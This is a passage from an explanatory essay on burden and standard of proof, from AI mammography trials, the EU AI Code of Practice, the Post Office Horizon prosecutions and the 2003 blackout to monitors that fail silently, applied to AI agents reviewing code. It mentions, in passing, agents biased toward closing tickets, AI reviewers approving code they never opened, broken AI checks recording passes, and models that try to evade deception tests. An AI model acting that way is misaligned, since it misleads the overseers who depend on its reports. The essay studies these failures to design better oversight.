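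*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.2, the limit set by a 20 percent margin, but it would have failed with a 15 percent margin.

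The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It would also have failed an equivalence test with limits of 0.83 (1/1.2) and 1.2, because the interval's lower end, 0.65, is below 0.83. That would not have been a concern, because it would have reflected the possibility that AI leads to far fewer interval cancers. The non-inferiority margin allowed for about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

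The AI group also had a higher detection probability, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Most of the gain came from additional cancers found at screening. By the published rates, the detection probability would have risen to about 78 percent even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness, so interval cancers are better evidence of whether a clear result can be trusted.

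A software company could run a similar trial on its agents by randomly assigning bug reports to two ways of checking, then counting the faults that users later find in code each had cleared. This takes time, but it measures missed problems in real work instead of estimating them from planted faults.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI safety. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a given risk, it has less testing to do.

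According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, a company that trains three sizes of a model together could show that the largest is safe and apply similar safeguards to the smaller ones.

The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

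1. The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

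A company that meets these conditions does not have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

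The second condition resembles a one-sided test in which low scores are good, because a less capable model can usually do less harm. But it has no numerical margin, confidence level or minimum number of questions. Suppose the reference scores 60 percent on 1,000 questions and the new model scores 61, with 12 percent churn. The 95 percent interval for the increase runs from −1.1 to 3.1 points, so the new model would fail a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Under the code, the company is the first to judge whether a one-point increase is negligible.

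The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. Like a wide confidence interval, and unlike a statistical margin, this safety margin makes the comparison stricter when the measurements are poor. However, the company decides how wide is sufficient.

Careless testing is again a danger, because a benchmark run that fails to bring out the new model's abilities gives it a low score, which helps it pass. The code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art testing methods, including for the benchmarks in this comparison.

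The other two conditions go further than a statistical test because they cover differences that no benchmark measures. However, both depend on the company not having found a problem, and a company that has not looked hard for new dangers will foresee few of them and know of few differences.

The code protects better against drift. On a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the full assessment cannot serve as the reference for the next model, because it has not completed that assessment. Each new model is then compared with one that had the full assessment or was already on the market. The exception for older models is the weak point, because a company can use one as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it fully.

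A reference can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The code does not automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

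## Who has to prove what

With only 400 test questions, neither version of the shop's instructions could pass a non-inferiority test, so the choice between them depended on which one was required to pass. A burden of proof settles such cases by fixing in advance which side must produce evidence and which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. Courts need such rules because they have to decide every case, even when the evidence is poor. Lawyers distinguish four parts of the problem.

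A party with the *burden of producing evidence* on a point has to put forward some evidence before the court will consider that point. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the other man swing first.

The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the court is still unsure at the end. Once there is some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution has to disprove it, so a jury that can't tell who swung first must acquit.

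The *standard of proof* is how sure the court has to be. A customer who sues a shop for overcharging her wins if her account is more likely true than not, but a jury can convict the shop's owner of fraud only if it is sure he is guilty.

A *presumption* is something a court accepts until there is evidence against it. For example, courts presume that a contract is genuine unless somebody shows it is fake (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Green says courts could not function without presumptions, because the parties would have to prove everything.

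The agent with the invoice ticket makes two decisions, and each can have its own burden of proof. It needs some evidence that the rounding is wrong before it edits the code, and some evidence that the rounding is right before it closes the ticket. If the evidence is weak, it may have to leave the code unchanged and the ticket open.

### How sure an agent has to be

The right standard of proof depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that the program still has a problem, and let L be the cost of a missed problem divided by the cost of a needless change. If a needless change costs 1, leaving the program alone has an expected cost of p × L, and changing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Leaving it alone is at least as good when

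p × L ≤ 1 − p, which means p ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

If a missed rounding fault would cost the shop 20 times as much as a needless change, a no-change claim is justified only when the chance of a remaining problem is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Only the stronger invoice check meets this limit. A clean result from it left a 2.3 percent chance of a problem, compared with 16 percent for the weaker check described earlier.

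| Cost of a missed problem, compared with a needless change | Highest acceptable chance of a problem | Is 16% low enough? | Is 2.3% low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 times | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 times | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| 100 times | 1.0% | No | No |

Legal standards fit the same formula. In most civil cases, a mistake in favor of either side is about equally bad, so the standard is "more likely than not", or above 50 percent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure.

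The formula also shows how reliable a check must be. If the initial chance of a fault is 30 percent, passing the check has to lower the odds of a fault from 3:7 to 1:20, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.117. A check that wrongly flags 10 percent of correct programs must therefore have about a 90 percent chance of detecting a fault.

All this assumes that a change always repairs the fault. If the agent's repairs work only a fraction r of the time, and the failed ones do no further harm, the limit becomes 1/(1 + rL). An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time should leave the program alone at any risk up to 16.7 percent, so even the weaker check would be enough. But because this agent leaves the program alone only because it is bad at repairs, it can claim that no change it could make would be better, which is reading (e), but not that the program is correct.

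Often there is a third option, a better check. Count a needless change as a loss of 1, and suppose a person can settle the question at a loss of 0.5. At a 16 percent risk, the average loss is 3.2 from leaving the program alone and 0.84 from changing it, so the extra check is the best choice. At 2.3 percent, the average loss from leaving it alone falls to 0.47, and the extra check is no longer worthwhile.

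The agent shouldn't choose L, for the same reason it shouldn't choose its own margin. An agent biased toward closing tickets could always close them by assuming that missed problems do little harm.

### Acquitted, but not shown to be innocent

A verdict of "not guilty" means only that the prosecution did not meet its burden of proof, though people often read it as a finding that the defendant didn't do it. A jury that thinks the defendant is 80 percent likely to be guilty should acquit, just as it should if it is certain he is innocent.

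For about three centuries, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of "not guilty" or "not proven". Boing Boing's *Scotland abolished its 300-year-old 'not proven' verdict* quotes a popular definition of the second as "not guilty, but don't do it again." Both verdicts had the same legal effect, but many people took "not proven" as an accusation.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, abolished the not proven verdict. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, which says the change should make decisions clearer, fairer and more transparent. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that it applies to jury trials in which the indictment had not been read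 to the jury before that date, and to trials without a jury in which no witness had been sworn by then. The society still had significant concerns about losing the verdict.

On the same day, the majority needed to convict rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. A defendant whom nine jurors think guilty now gets the same acquittal as one whom nobody suspects, so Scottish acquittals carry less information than they used to.

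Abolishing Scotland's "not proven" verdict may be right for a court, because the verdict left people under suspicion with no means of clearing themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a ticket marked "could not tell", because a program has no reputation to protect. The next developer also benefits from knowing whether an agent established that the program was correct or only failed to find a fault.

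American law has separate procedures for people who want a finding of innocence. In California, someone who was arrested but not convicted can ask for a declaration of factual innocence. The person must first show that there is no reasonable cause to believe they committed the offence, and if they do, the authorities have to show that there is. Reasonable cause is a much lower bar than proof of guilt, so someone acquitted at trial can easily be refused the declaration. Likewise, wrongly convicted people who seek compensation from the federal government must show, by a court certificate or a pardon, that they did not commit the acts they were charged with or that those acts were not a crime, so winning an appeal on a technical point is not enough.

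The same evidence can thus fail to prove a person guilty and fail to prove them factually innocent, because the two findings put the burden of proof on different sides. An agent's "no fault found" is like an acquittal. The agent has to prove reading (d), that the program meets its specification, separately, as a person does to be declared factually innocent.

### The presumption that computers work

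The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a rule that English criminal courts used to apply, section 69 of a 1984 Act. Anyone who wanted to use a computer's document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show either that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document.

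In 1997 the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the commission was wrong to base its recommendation on simple breath-testing devices.

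Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that the threshold for rebutting this presumption is low in principle. Once a defendant has met it, the prosecution has to prove to the criminal standard that the computer was reliable. So the defendant only had to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion stayed with the prosecution.

The Post Office's prosecutions showed how much harm that lighter burden could do. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. According to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, the Post Office relied on the presumption in those prosecutions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that there were reportedly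 more than 900 convictions based on Horizon between 1999 and 2015. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, was imprisoned in 2010, while pregnant, for a theft of about £74,000 that she had not committed.

To challenge Horizon, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists obstacles including incomplete disclosure, the cost of experts, and judges and lawyers who lacked technical knowledge and were unwilling to question computer evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, calls the burden unmanageable for defendants and argues for moving it to the prosecution.

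In December 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

It isn't clear how much of this to blame on the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the wrongful convictions highlighted the presumption's limitations. On another view, the main failure was disclosure. If the Post Office had disclosed what it knew, many defendants could have met the low threshold, and the law would not have needed to change. But that is also an argument against the presumption, because a rule that works only if the stronger party volunteers evidence against itself gives that party a reason not to look for any. Under section 69, the Post Office would at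 least have had to produce some evidence.

A presumption can also be true in general but unreliable in the cases where people use it. Imagine an accounting system in 10,000 branches that falsely reports a shortfall in ten of them each year, while thieves cause real shortfalls in another ten. The system is right about 99.9 percent of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 20 branches with reported shortfalls, and half of those shortfalls are false. The court needs to know what share of reported shortfalls come from software errors, and it can learn almost nothing about that from the fact that computers usually work. Bug reports select cases in the same way, so an agent that dismisses a customer's complaint because the invoice program is nearly always right is making the same mistake as the courts.

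### The state of reform in 2026

The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports that a House of Lords amendment in February 2026 would have brought section 69 back. The more selective version that peers debated on 10 March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: when nobody challenges it, when the court thinks nobody reasonably could, or when the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable. The transcript records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister engaged with her concerns.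 Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, thought the minister wanted to use court procedure rules instead. He also passed on her summary of practice abroad. French courts want proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts rely on a system's output only after formal testing, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authenticating evidence.

Arbuthnot accepted that new rules might help, but said they would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Parallel Parliament also records that, in the same debate, Lord Beamish described the first appeal over Capture, the faulty program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon. The defendant had died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

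The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee, which writes the procedure rules, approved draft amendments on computer evidence and hearsay, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June and mostly in force since 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Neither the Bill nor those rules removed the presumption.

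American rule-makers have also hesitated. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707 for machine output that would have to pass the reliability test for expert evidence if a human expert presented it. Under that test, whoever offers the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable. According to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the committee revised the proposal in May 2026 but planned further study instead of recommending adoption.

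The withdrawn March amendment is the most useful model for AI agents. Under it, nobody has to prove that every computer works, but a reasonable challenge moves the burden of proof to the side that relies on the output. An agent could close most tickets with a short standard record of its checks. If a customer names an invoice that still looks wrong, the agent should have to prove its claim that nothing needs to change, because it has the logs and the customer doesn't.

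### Whether developers must show that a model is safe

In 2023, AI safety researchers had a similar argument about tests for dangerous abilities. Some people who worked on these tests assumed that a company could release a model unless the testers found something dangerous. Critics instead wanted to require developers to present evidence of safety, which a government body or a government-approved one would review. They compared this to drug approval, where the manufacturer has to show that a drug works and is safe.

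One reply was that requiring developers to prove an advanced model safe amounts to banning its release, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. Another participant suggested the term "burden of evidence", since in practice a developer would probably report how much effort went into attacking the model without success.

Others worried that delay could do harm. Drug regulators have kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and strict rules might hold back careful developers while careless ones went ahead. One person preferred to model the rules on aviation. The reply was that hardly anyone complains about too much safety in aviation, whereas AI regulators, like drug regulators, will face complaints that they are too strict and that they are too lax.

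There was also a technical worry that regulators could miss the best evidence if they accepted only test results. To test a model for deception, testers have to outwit a capable opponent that is trying to avoid detection, and it may be easier to train a model that doesn't deceive. Supporters of the burden agreed that regulators should also accept evidence about how a developer trained the model.

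Much of the disagreement came from treating the burden of proof and the standard of proof as one thing. The original proposal put the burden on developers and also asked for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". Only the second part threatens to become a ban, since a developer could carry the burden under a lower standard, or under one that depends on the harm in question. Under the cost formula, if releasing a dangerous model is a hundred thousand times as bad as holding back a safe one, the acceptable probability of danger is about one in 100,000. Clean test runs alone are unlikely to meet that standard, since Kaur's calculations require about 300,000 clean prompts just to put a 95 percent upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of a harm. A developer would also need other kinds of evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards would still work if the model had the dangerous ability.

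Lawmakers have since moved part of the burden of proof to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code agree to give the AI Office a justification for accepting a model's risks. Neither the Act nor the code requires a licence before release, so a developer whose evidence is unconvincing can still release the model unless a regulator acts.

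### Test reports without a failing grade

Evidence is of little use if nobody knows which results would have counted against the model. That was the main complaint in 2025 about AI companies' reports arguing that their models were not too dangerous. The objection to OpenAI's report on o3, described earlier, applied to other companies too. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in biology, but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison and no statement of what results would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That only compares it with another model, which Anthropic suspected might itself be dangerous.

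The companies could also influence the scores by how they tested, and a company that benefits from a low score has little reason to look for a higher one. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

None of this means the models were dangerous. DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to suggest safety, even according to the same criticism. The objection was that a step was missing between the results and the conclusion, and that there was no way to hold a company to its interpretation.

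The EU code, published in July 2025, requires much of what was missing. A signatory must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and its report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. But the company writes the criteria itself, and most of the report can stay confidential between the company and the AI Office, so outsiders may be no more able to check the reasoning than they were in 2025.

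### Stronger safeguards because of doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could no longer clearly do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model could give such help. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

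Anthropic decided to add safeguards because it could not show that the danger was absent, so the burden of proof was on the claim that the model was safe enough without them. In the cost formula, the needless change is adding safeguards the model doesn't need, which would cost some money and wrongly block some questions. If missing a real danger is a thousand times worse than that, Anthropic should add the safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent, even if it believes the model is probably harmless.

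The same doubt would not automatically justify a more drastic response. If the alternative to ordinary safeguards were abandoning the model, a needless change would do far more harm, so L would be smaller and the acceptable probability of danger would be higher.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This approach becomes less informative as models improve. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out the next thresholds with confidence, partly because the model scored so well on the tests meant to rule them out. Once no test can rule anything out, every new model gets the stronger safeguards, and the question becomes whether those safeguards work. The evidence that they do is again largely a series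 of failed attacks, with the limits of that kind of evidence.

Letting the developer decide what it can rule out also has a weakness. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4, released on the same day as Opus 4, only the ordinary safeguards. That decision depended on thresholds that the company mostly did not explain, according to the 2025 criticism.

### When nobody can meet the burden

Most burdens of proof require less than certainty, which weakens the objection that nobody can prove an absence. For the invoice program, an agent only needs to get the chance of a problem below 4.8 percent. But a claim about everything people might do with a language model may never have enough evidence to meet a strict standard. The honest options are then to claim less, to limit the harm if the claim is wrong, or to accept that the activity has to wait. The fact that nobody can meet the standard is a poor reason to lower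 it, because it was based on the consequences of error, which have not changed.

Placing the burden of proof on whoever wants a change has the opposite danger, because it can protect a bad state. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as right until somebody proved them wrong, which hundreds of people could not do. The same can happen with an agent. Suppose it has ten tickets, each with a 40 percent chance of a live fault, and may edit a program only when a fault is more likely than not. It leaves all ten programs alone, and about four faults remain. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless change, this rule leads to about 80 units of harm, whereas editing all ten programs would lead to about 6 if the repairs work.

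Still, it is often sensible to require evidence for a change. FixedBench showed that agents readily edit working code, and a bad edit to a payment system can do more damage than the original fault. The harm comes when people treat the failure to justify an edit as proof that the program is correct. A shop can require good evidence before an agent edits the tax module and still keep the ticket open, with a review date, until there is equally good evidence that the totals are right.

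## How silence gets mistaken for confirmation

An edit can also go live because no report arrived at all. Suppose the shop uses one agent to edit the invoice program and a second to review each edit. The reviewer posts a comment only if it finds a problem, and a script merges any edit that has gone thirty minutes without a comment. The script treats silence as approval, but the silence could have any of these causes:

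| What happened | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The check ran and found nothing | The reviewer recomputed the totals and they matched |
| The check never started | Somebody updated the script and deleted the line that starts the reviewer |
| The check crashed | The reviewer ran out of memory halfway through |
| The checker lacked access | Its password for the test database had expired |
| The check covered only part of the work | The reviewer read three of the five changed files |
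| The report got lost | The reviewer found a wrong total, but its comment never reached the script |

The reviewer cleared the edit only in the first case. In the last case it found the fault, but the script merged the edit anyway. Clean reviews are common, so a broken reviewer doesn't stand out.

Even occasional outages weaken the evidence considerably. Earlier, a check that detects 95 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct programs lowered the chance of a fault from 30 to 2.3 percent. Suppose the same check is down a tenth of the time and nobody can tell when. If u is the share of time it is down, the likelihood ratio of silence is

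[u + (1 − u)(1 − d)] / [u + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

where d is again the detection probability and f the rate of false rejections. With u at 0.1, the ratio is 0.145/0.91, or 0.16, and the chance of a fault after silence is 6.4 percent. That is above the 4.8 percent limit that applied when a missed fault cost 20 times as much as a needless change. A better reviewer would help only a little. One that never missed a fault while it was running would still leave a 4.5 percent chance, because a tenth of the faults would arrive during outages.

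### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, some of them for two days. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the alarms in an Ohio control room had stopped working that afternoon without anyone there realising.

The control room belonged to the utility FirstEnergy. Nobody can watch every reading from a power grid at once, so operators relied on software that sounded an alarm when a reading crossed a limit or a line switched off. Shortly after 14:14 this software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms appeared on the screens or in the log. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations.

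At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line that had briefly switched off. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the alarm software, still stalled, moved to the backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, saw that all the expected processes were running, and believed they had fixed it. But the alarms were still frozen, and nobody had checked with the control room. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The IT staff first heard about the alarm failure at 15:42, from an operator.

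Several of the table's causes of silence occurred that afternoon. The alarm software had failed, and the restart check tested only whether programs were running, not whether an alarm would sound. The regional coordinator, MISO, received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff missed them. The staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they learned of the first line's failure only that evening, from a log.

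The operators also used the missing alarms as evidence against callers who correctly reported trouble. They compared the reports with their outdated picture of the grid and discounted them. An agent could do the same if it rejected a customer's complaint because the reviewer had raised no objection.

While FirstEnergy's servers were down, paper charts kept scrolling and the pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. A regular "all is well" message has the same weakness if a stalled program can keep sending it, so the message should include something that only a working check could produce, such as its result on a test case it has just received.

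If the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have scanned the displays by hand, though slowly. Some alarm systems can report their own failure, but FirstEnergy's could not. The investigators also blamed untrimmed trees, a poor understanding of the grid and weak support from the coordinator.

### Letters that need a reply only if something is wrong

An auditor who writes to a company's customers to check how much they owe has to decide what an unanswered letter means. A positive confirmation request asks for a reply in every case, and a negative one asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees with the stated amount. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to auditors of American listed companies, negative requests provide significantly weaker evidence and are never sufficient alone.

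Suppose an auditor sends 100 negative requests and two customers object. The other 98 may have checked the amount and agreed, or they may have thrown the letter away or noticed a mistake in their own favour. If the auditor sends 100 positive requests and 70 customers reply, the auditor knows which 30 accounts still have no reply.

The auditor then has to follow up on each nonresponse and, if that fails, look for other evidence, such as a later payment or shipping documents. A letter returned undelivered counts as a nonresponse, as does a reply given only by phone. The auditor must also send the requests and receive the answers directly, or through an intermediary whose controls the auditor has evaluated, so that the company has little chance to alter them. In the shop, the reviewer should likewise send its result straight to the merge script instead of through the agent that wrote the edit.

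Some positive requests leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. This can give more reliable evidence because the customer can't simply agree, but fewer customers may reply. A shop could similarly ask its reviewer for the correct total of an order instead of asking whether the total is right.

Auditors can still use negative requests alongside other tests. The PCAOB's examples of suitable conditions are a low risk of error backed by evidence about the company's controls, many small and similar items, and a good reason to expect few disagreements. Silence is safer to rely on under these conditions mainly because errors are unlikely anyway, so the silence itself adds little evidence.

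Auditors also word their conclusions according to how much work they did. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking things other than past accounts, distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives the typical wording. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner writes that "in our opinion" the company's statement is reasonable, and for limited assurance, only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material error.

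The second wording is close to "I found no problem", but it requires a planned search, though with fewer tests or smaller samples than the first. The assurance it gives can vary widely, so ICAEW thinks it especially important to describe the work in plain English. If a practitioner cannot reach either level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must state that they have reached no conclusion or withdraw. An AI reviewer that loses database access halfway through should do the same, because if it just stops, the merge script will treat that as a pass.

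### A missing record and a diligent search

American courts can accept the lack of a record as evidence that something never happened. Rule 803(10), reproduced in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, requires that a public office regularly kept records of that kind of event and that a "diligent search" failed to find one. These requirements resemble the conditions that make an argument from ignorance sound, which are a complete list and an exhaustive search.

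A bank robbery case shows what happens when the search is poor. The defendant's only alibi witness remembered the day because he had picked up an unemployment check. To discredit him, the prosecution called a Labor Department employee, who testified from a file that the witness had received no check that day. But the employee said the file was incomplete. It lacked cancelled checks and vouchers, among other things, and he couldn't say how anyone had searched for the records. According to a defence investigator, the colleague who had done the search thought the lack of a record did not mean there had been no payment, but the jury never heard this.

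The appeals court reversed the conviction, partly because of this testimony. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. William Eugene Robinson, Appellant*, Judge Meskill (1976) wrote that a "casual or partial search" is not enough to conclude that no record exists. The trial judge had let the jury decide how much weight to give the incomplete file, but Meskill held that the jury should not have seen evidence from such a search. An AI system could apply the same rule by not counting a partial review as a pass, instead of merging the edit with a warning that people may ignore.

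Rule 803(10) also treats silence as consent in one case. In a criminal trial, a prosecutor who wants to use a written certificate that no record exists must normally notify the defendant at least 14 days before trial. The court can admit the certificate only if the defendant doesn't object in writing within seven days of receiving the notice. The defendant has received a notice, has a deadline and can object with a short letter, whereas the shop's script has no record of whether the reviewer even received the edit.

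### Signals that need power to show "clear"

The inventor William Robinson ran into this problem on a Pennsylvania railway in 1870. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) reproduces his account. In his first system, a train's wheels pressed a lever that completed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. The signal needed a working circuit to show danger, so if a wire broke or the battery failed, it showed ALL CLEAR with a train on the line. It could also show ALL CLEAR if a train broke in two, because the front half reset the signal as it left while the back half was still on the track.

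In 1872 he reversed the design. A battery sent current through the rails to a relay, a switch that held the signal at "clear" as long as the current reached it. When a train arrived, its wheels connected the two rails and diverted the current, and a counterweight pulled the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire now had the same effect as a train, so the signal could show "clear" only while the equipment was working and the track was empty.

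According to Rail Engineer, a modern track circuit can prove that no train is present but cannot prove that one is, since any failure registers as a train. No-change claims should work the same way, with the merge script treating a broken reviewer like one that found a problem.

A fail-safe design protects only against the failures its designers considered. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009. Faulty electronics had produced a stray signal that resembled the normal one, so the track circuit showed the occupied track as empty. In 2005, track circuits near another station had also failed to detect stopped trains and nearly caused two collisions.

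An AI reviewer can fail in the same way by writing a fluent approval of code it never opened. Requiring a positive report doesn't prevent this, so somebody also has to test the reviewer. **NTSB hearing on Ft Totten**, a forum thread, reproduces the safety board's finding that the manufacturer's maintenance procedure would not have detected the stray signals. A new procedure could detect them, but unless technicians repeated it periodically, an unsafe condition might go undiscovered for some time.

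### How often to test the checker

Safety engineers calculate how much time a device spends broken without anyone knowing. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* separates this time from known downtime, such as repairs, when people can take other precautions. FirstEnergy's operators could have taken such precautions if they had known their alarms were down.

Suppose a device fails without notice at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every T hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts half the interval before the next test reveals it. The average share of time that the device is broken without anyone knowing is therefore about

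λT / 2

If the device fails on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, it will have an undetected failure about 4.4 percent of the time. Testing it monthly, or every 730 hours, reduces the figure to about 0.4 percent. The device fails just as often, but its failures don't last as long. These figures come from the formula λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The formula assumes that λT is small, that every test finds every failure, and that repairs are quick.

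Frequently updated software can break much more often. Suppose an AI reviewer stops working once every thousand hours, or about every six weeks. With monthly tests, the simple formula is no longer accurate, but by the exact calculation the reviewer would be broken without anyone knowing 29 percent of the time, on average. With daily tests, this falls to 1.2 percent.

Engineers usually apply the formula to equipment that has to act less than once a year, such as an emergency valve, whereas a reviewer may have to act hundreds of times a day. The formula still gives the share of edits that arrive while the reviewer is broken, provided that edits arrive evenly and ordinary work doesn't expose the failure. But the damage is much greater. If a reviewer of 200 edits a day broke halfway between yearly tests, 36,500 edits would go through before anyone knew.

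A test that covers only part of a device helps less than it seems to. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a hypothetical valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years. Its average chance of failing when needed is 3.2 percent. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects the types of failure that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, lowers that chance to 1.5 percent. But running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4 percent, because the other types of failure could still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

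Checking whether a reviewer's server is running is a partial test, much like the restart check at FirstEnergy. A team can test the whole chain, from starting the reviewer to delivering its report, by planting a fault in an edit and confirming that the script blocks it. If the fault gets through, the team also has to recheck every edit that passed since the last successful test, because nobody knows when the reviewer broke.

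### AI checks that stopped without notice

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents such failures in a working system of AI agents. A program summarised the results of automatic checks by counting those marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the program didn't count them, and the audit printed "all invariants hold", meaning that every rule was satisfied.

A later fault in the same system was harder to notice. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code for 67 checks was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran no code for these checks and recorded a pass each time. The team discovered this only when somebody added a new rule, deliberately broke it to test its check, and saw the check still pass.

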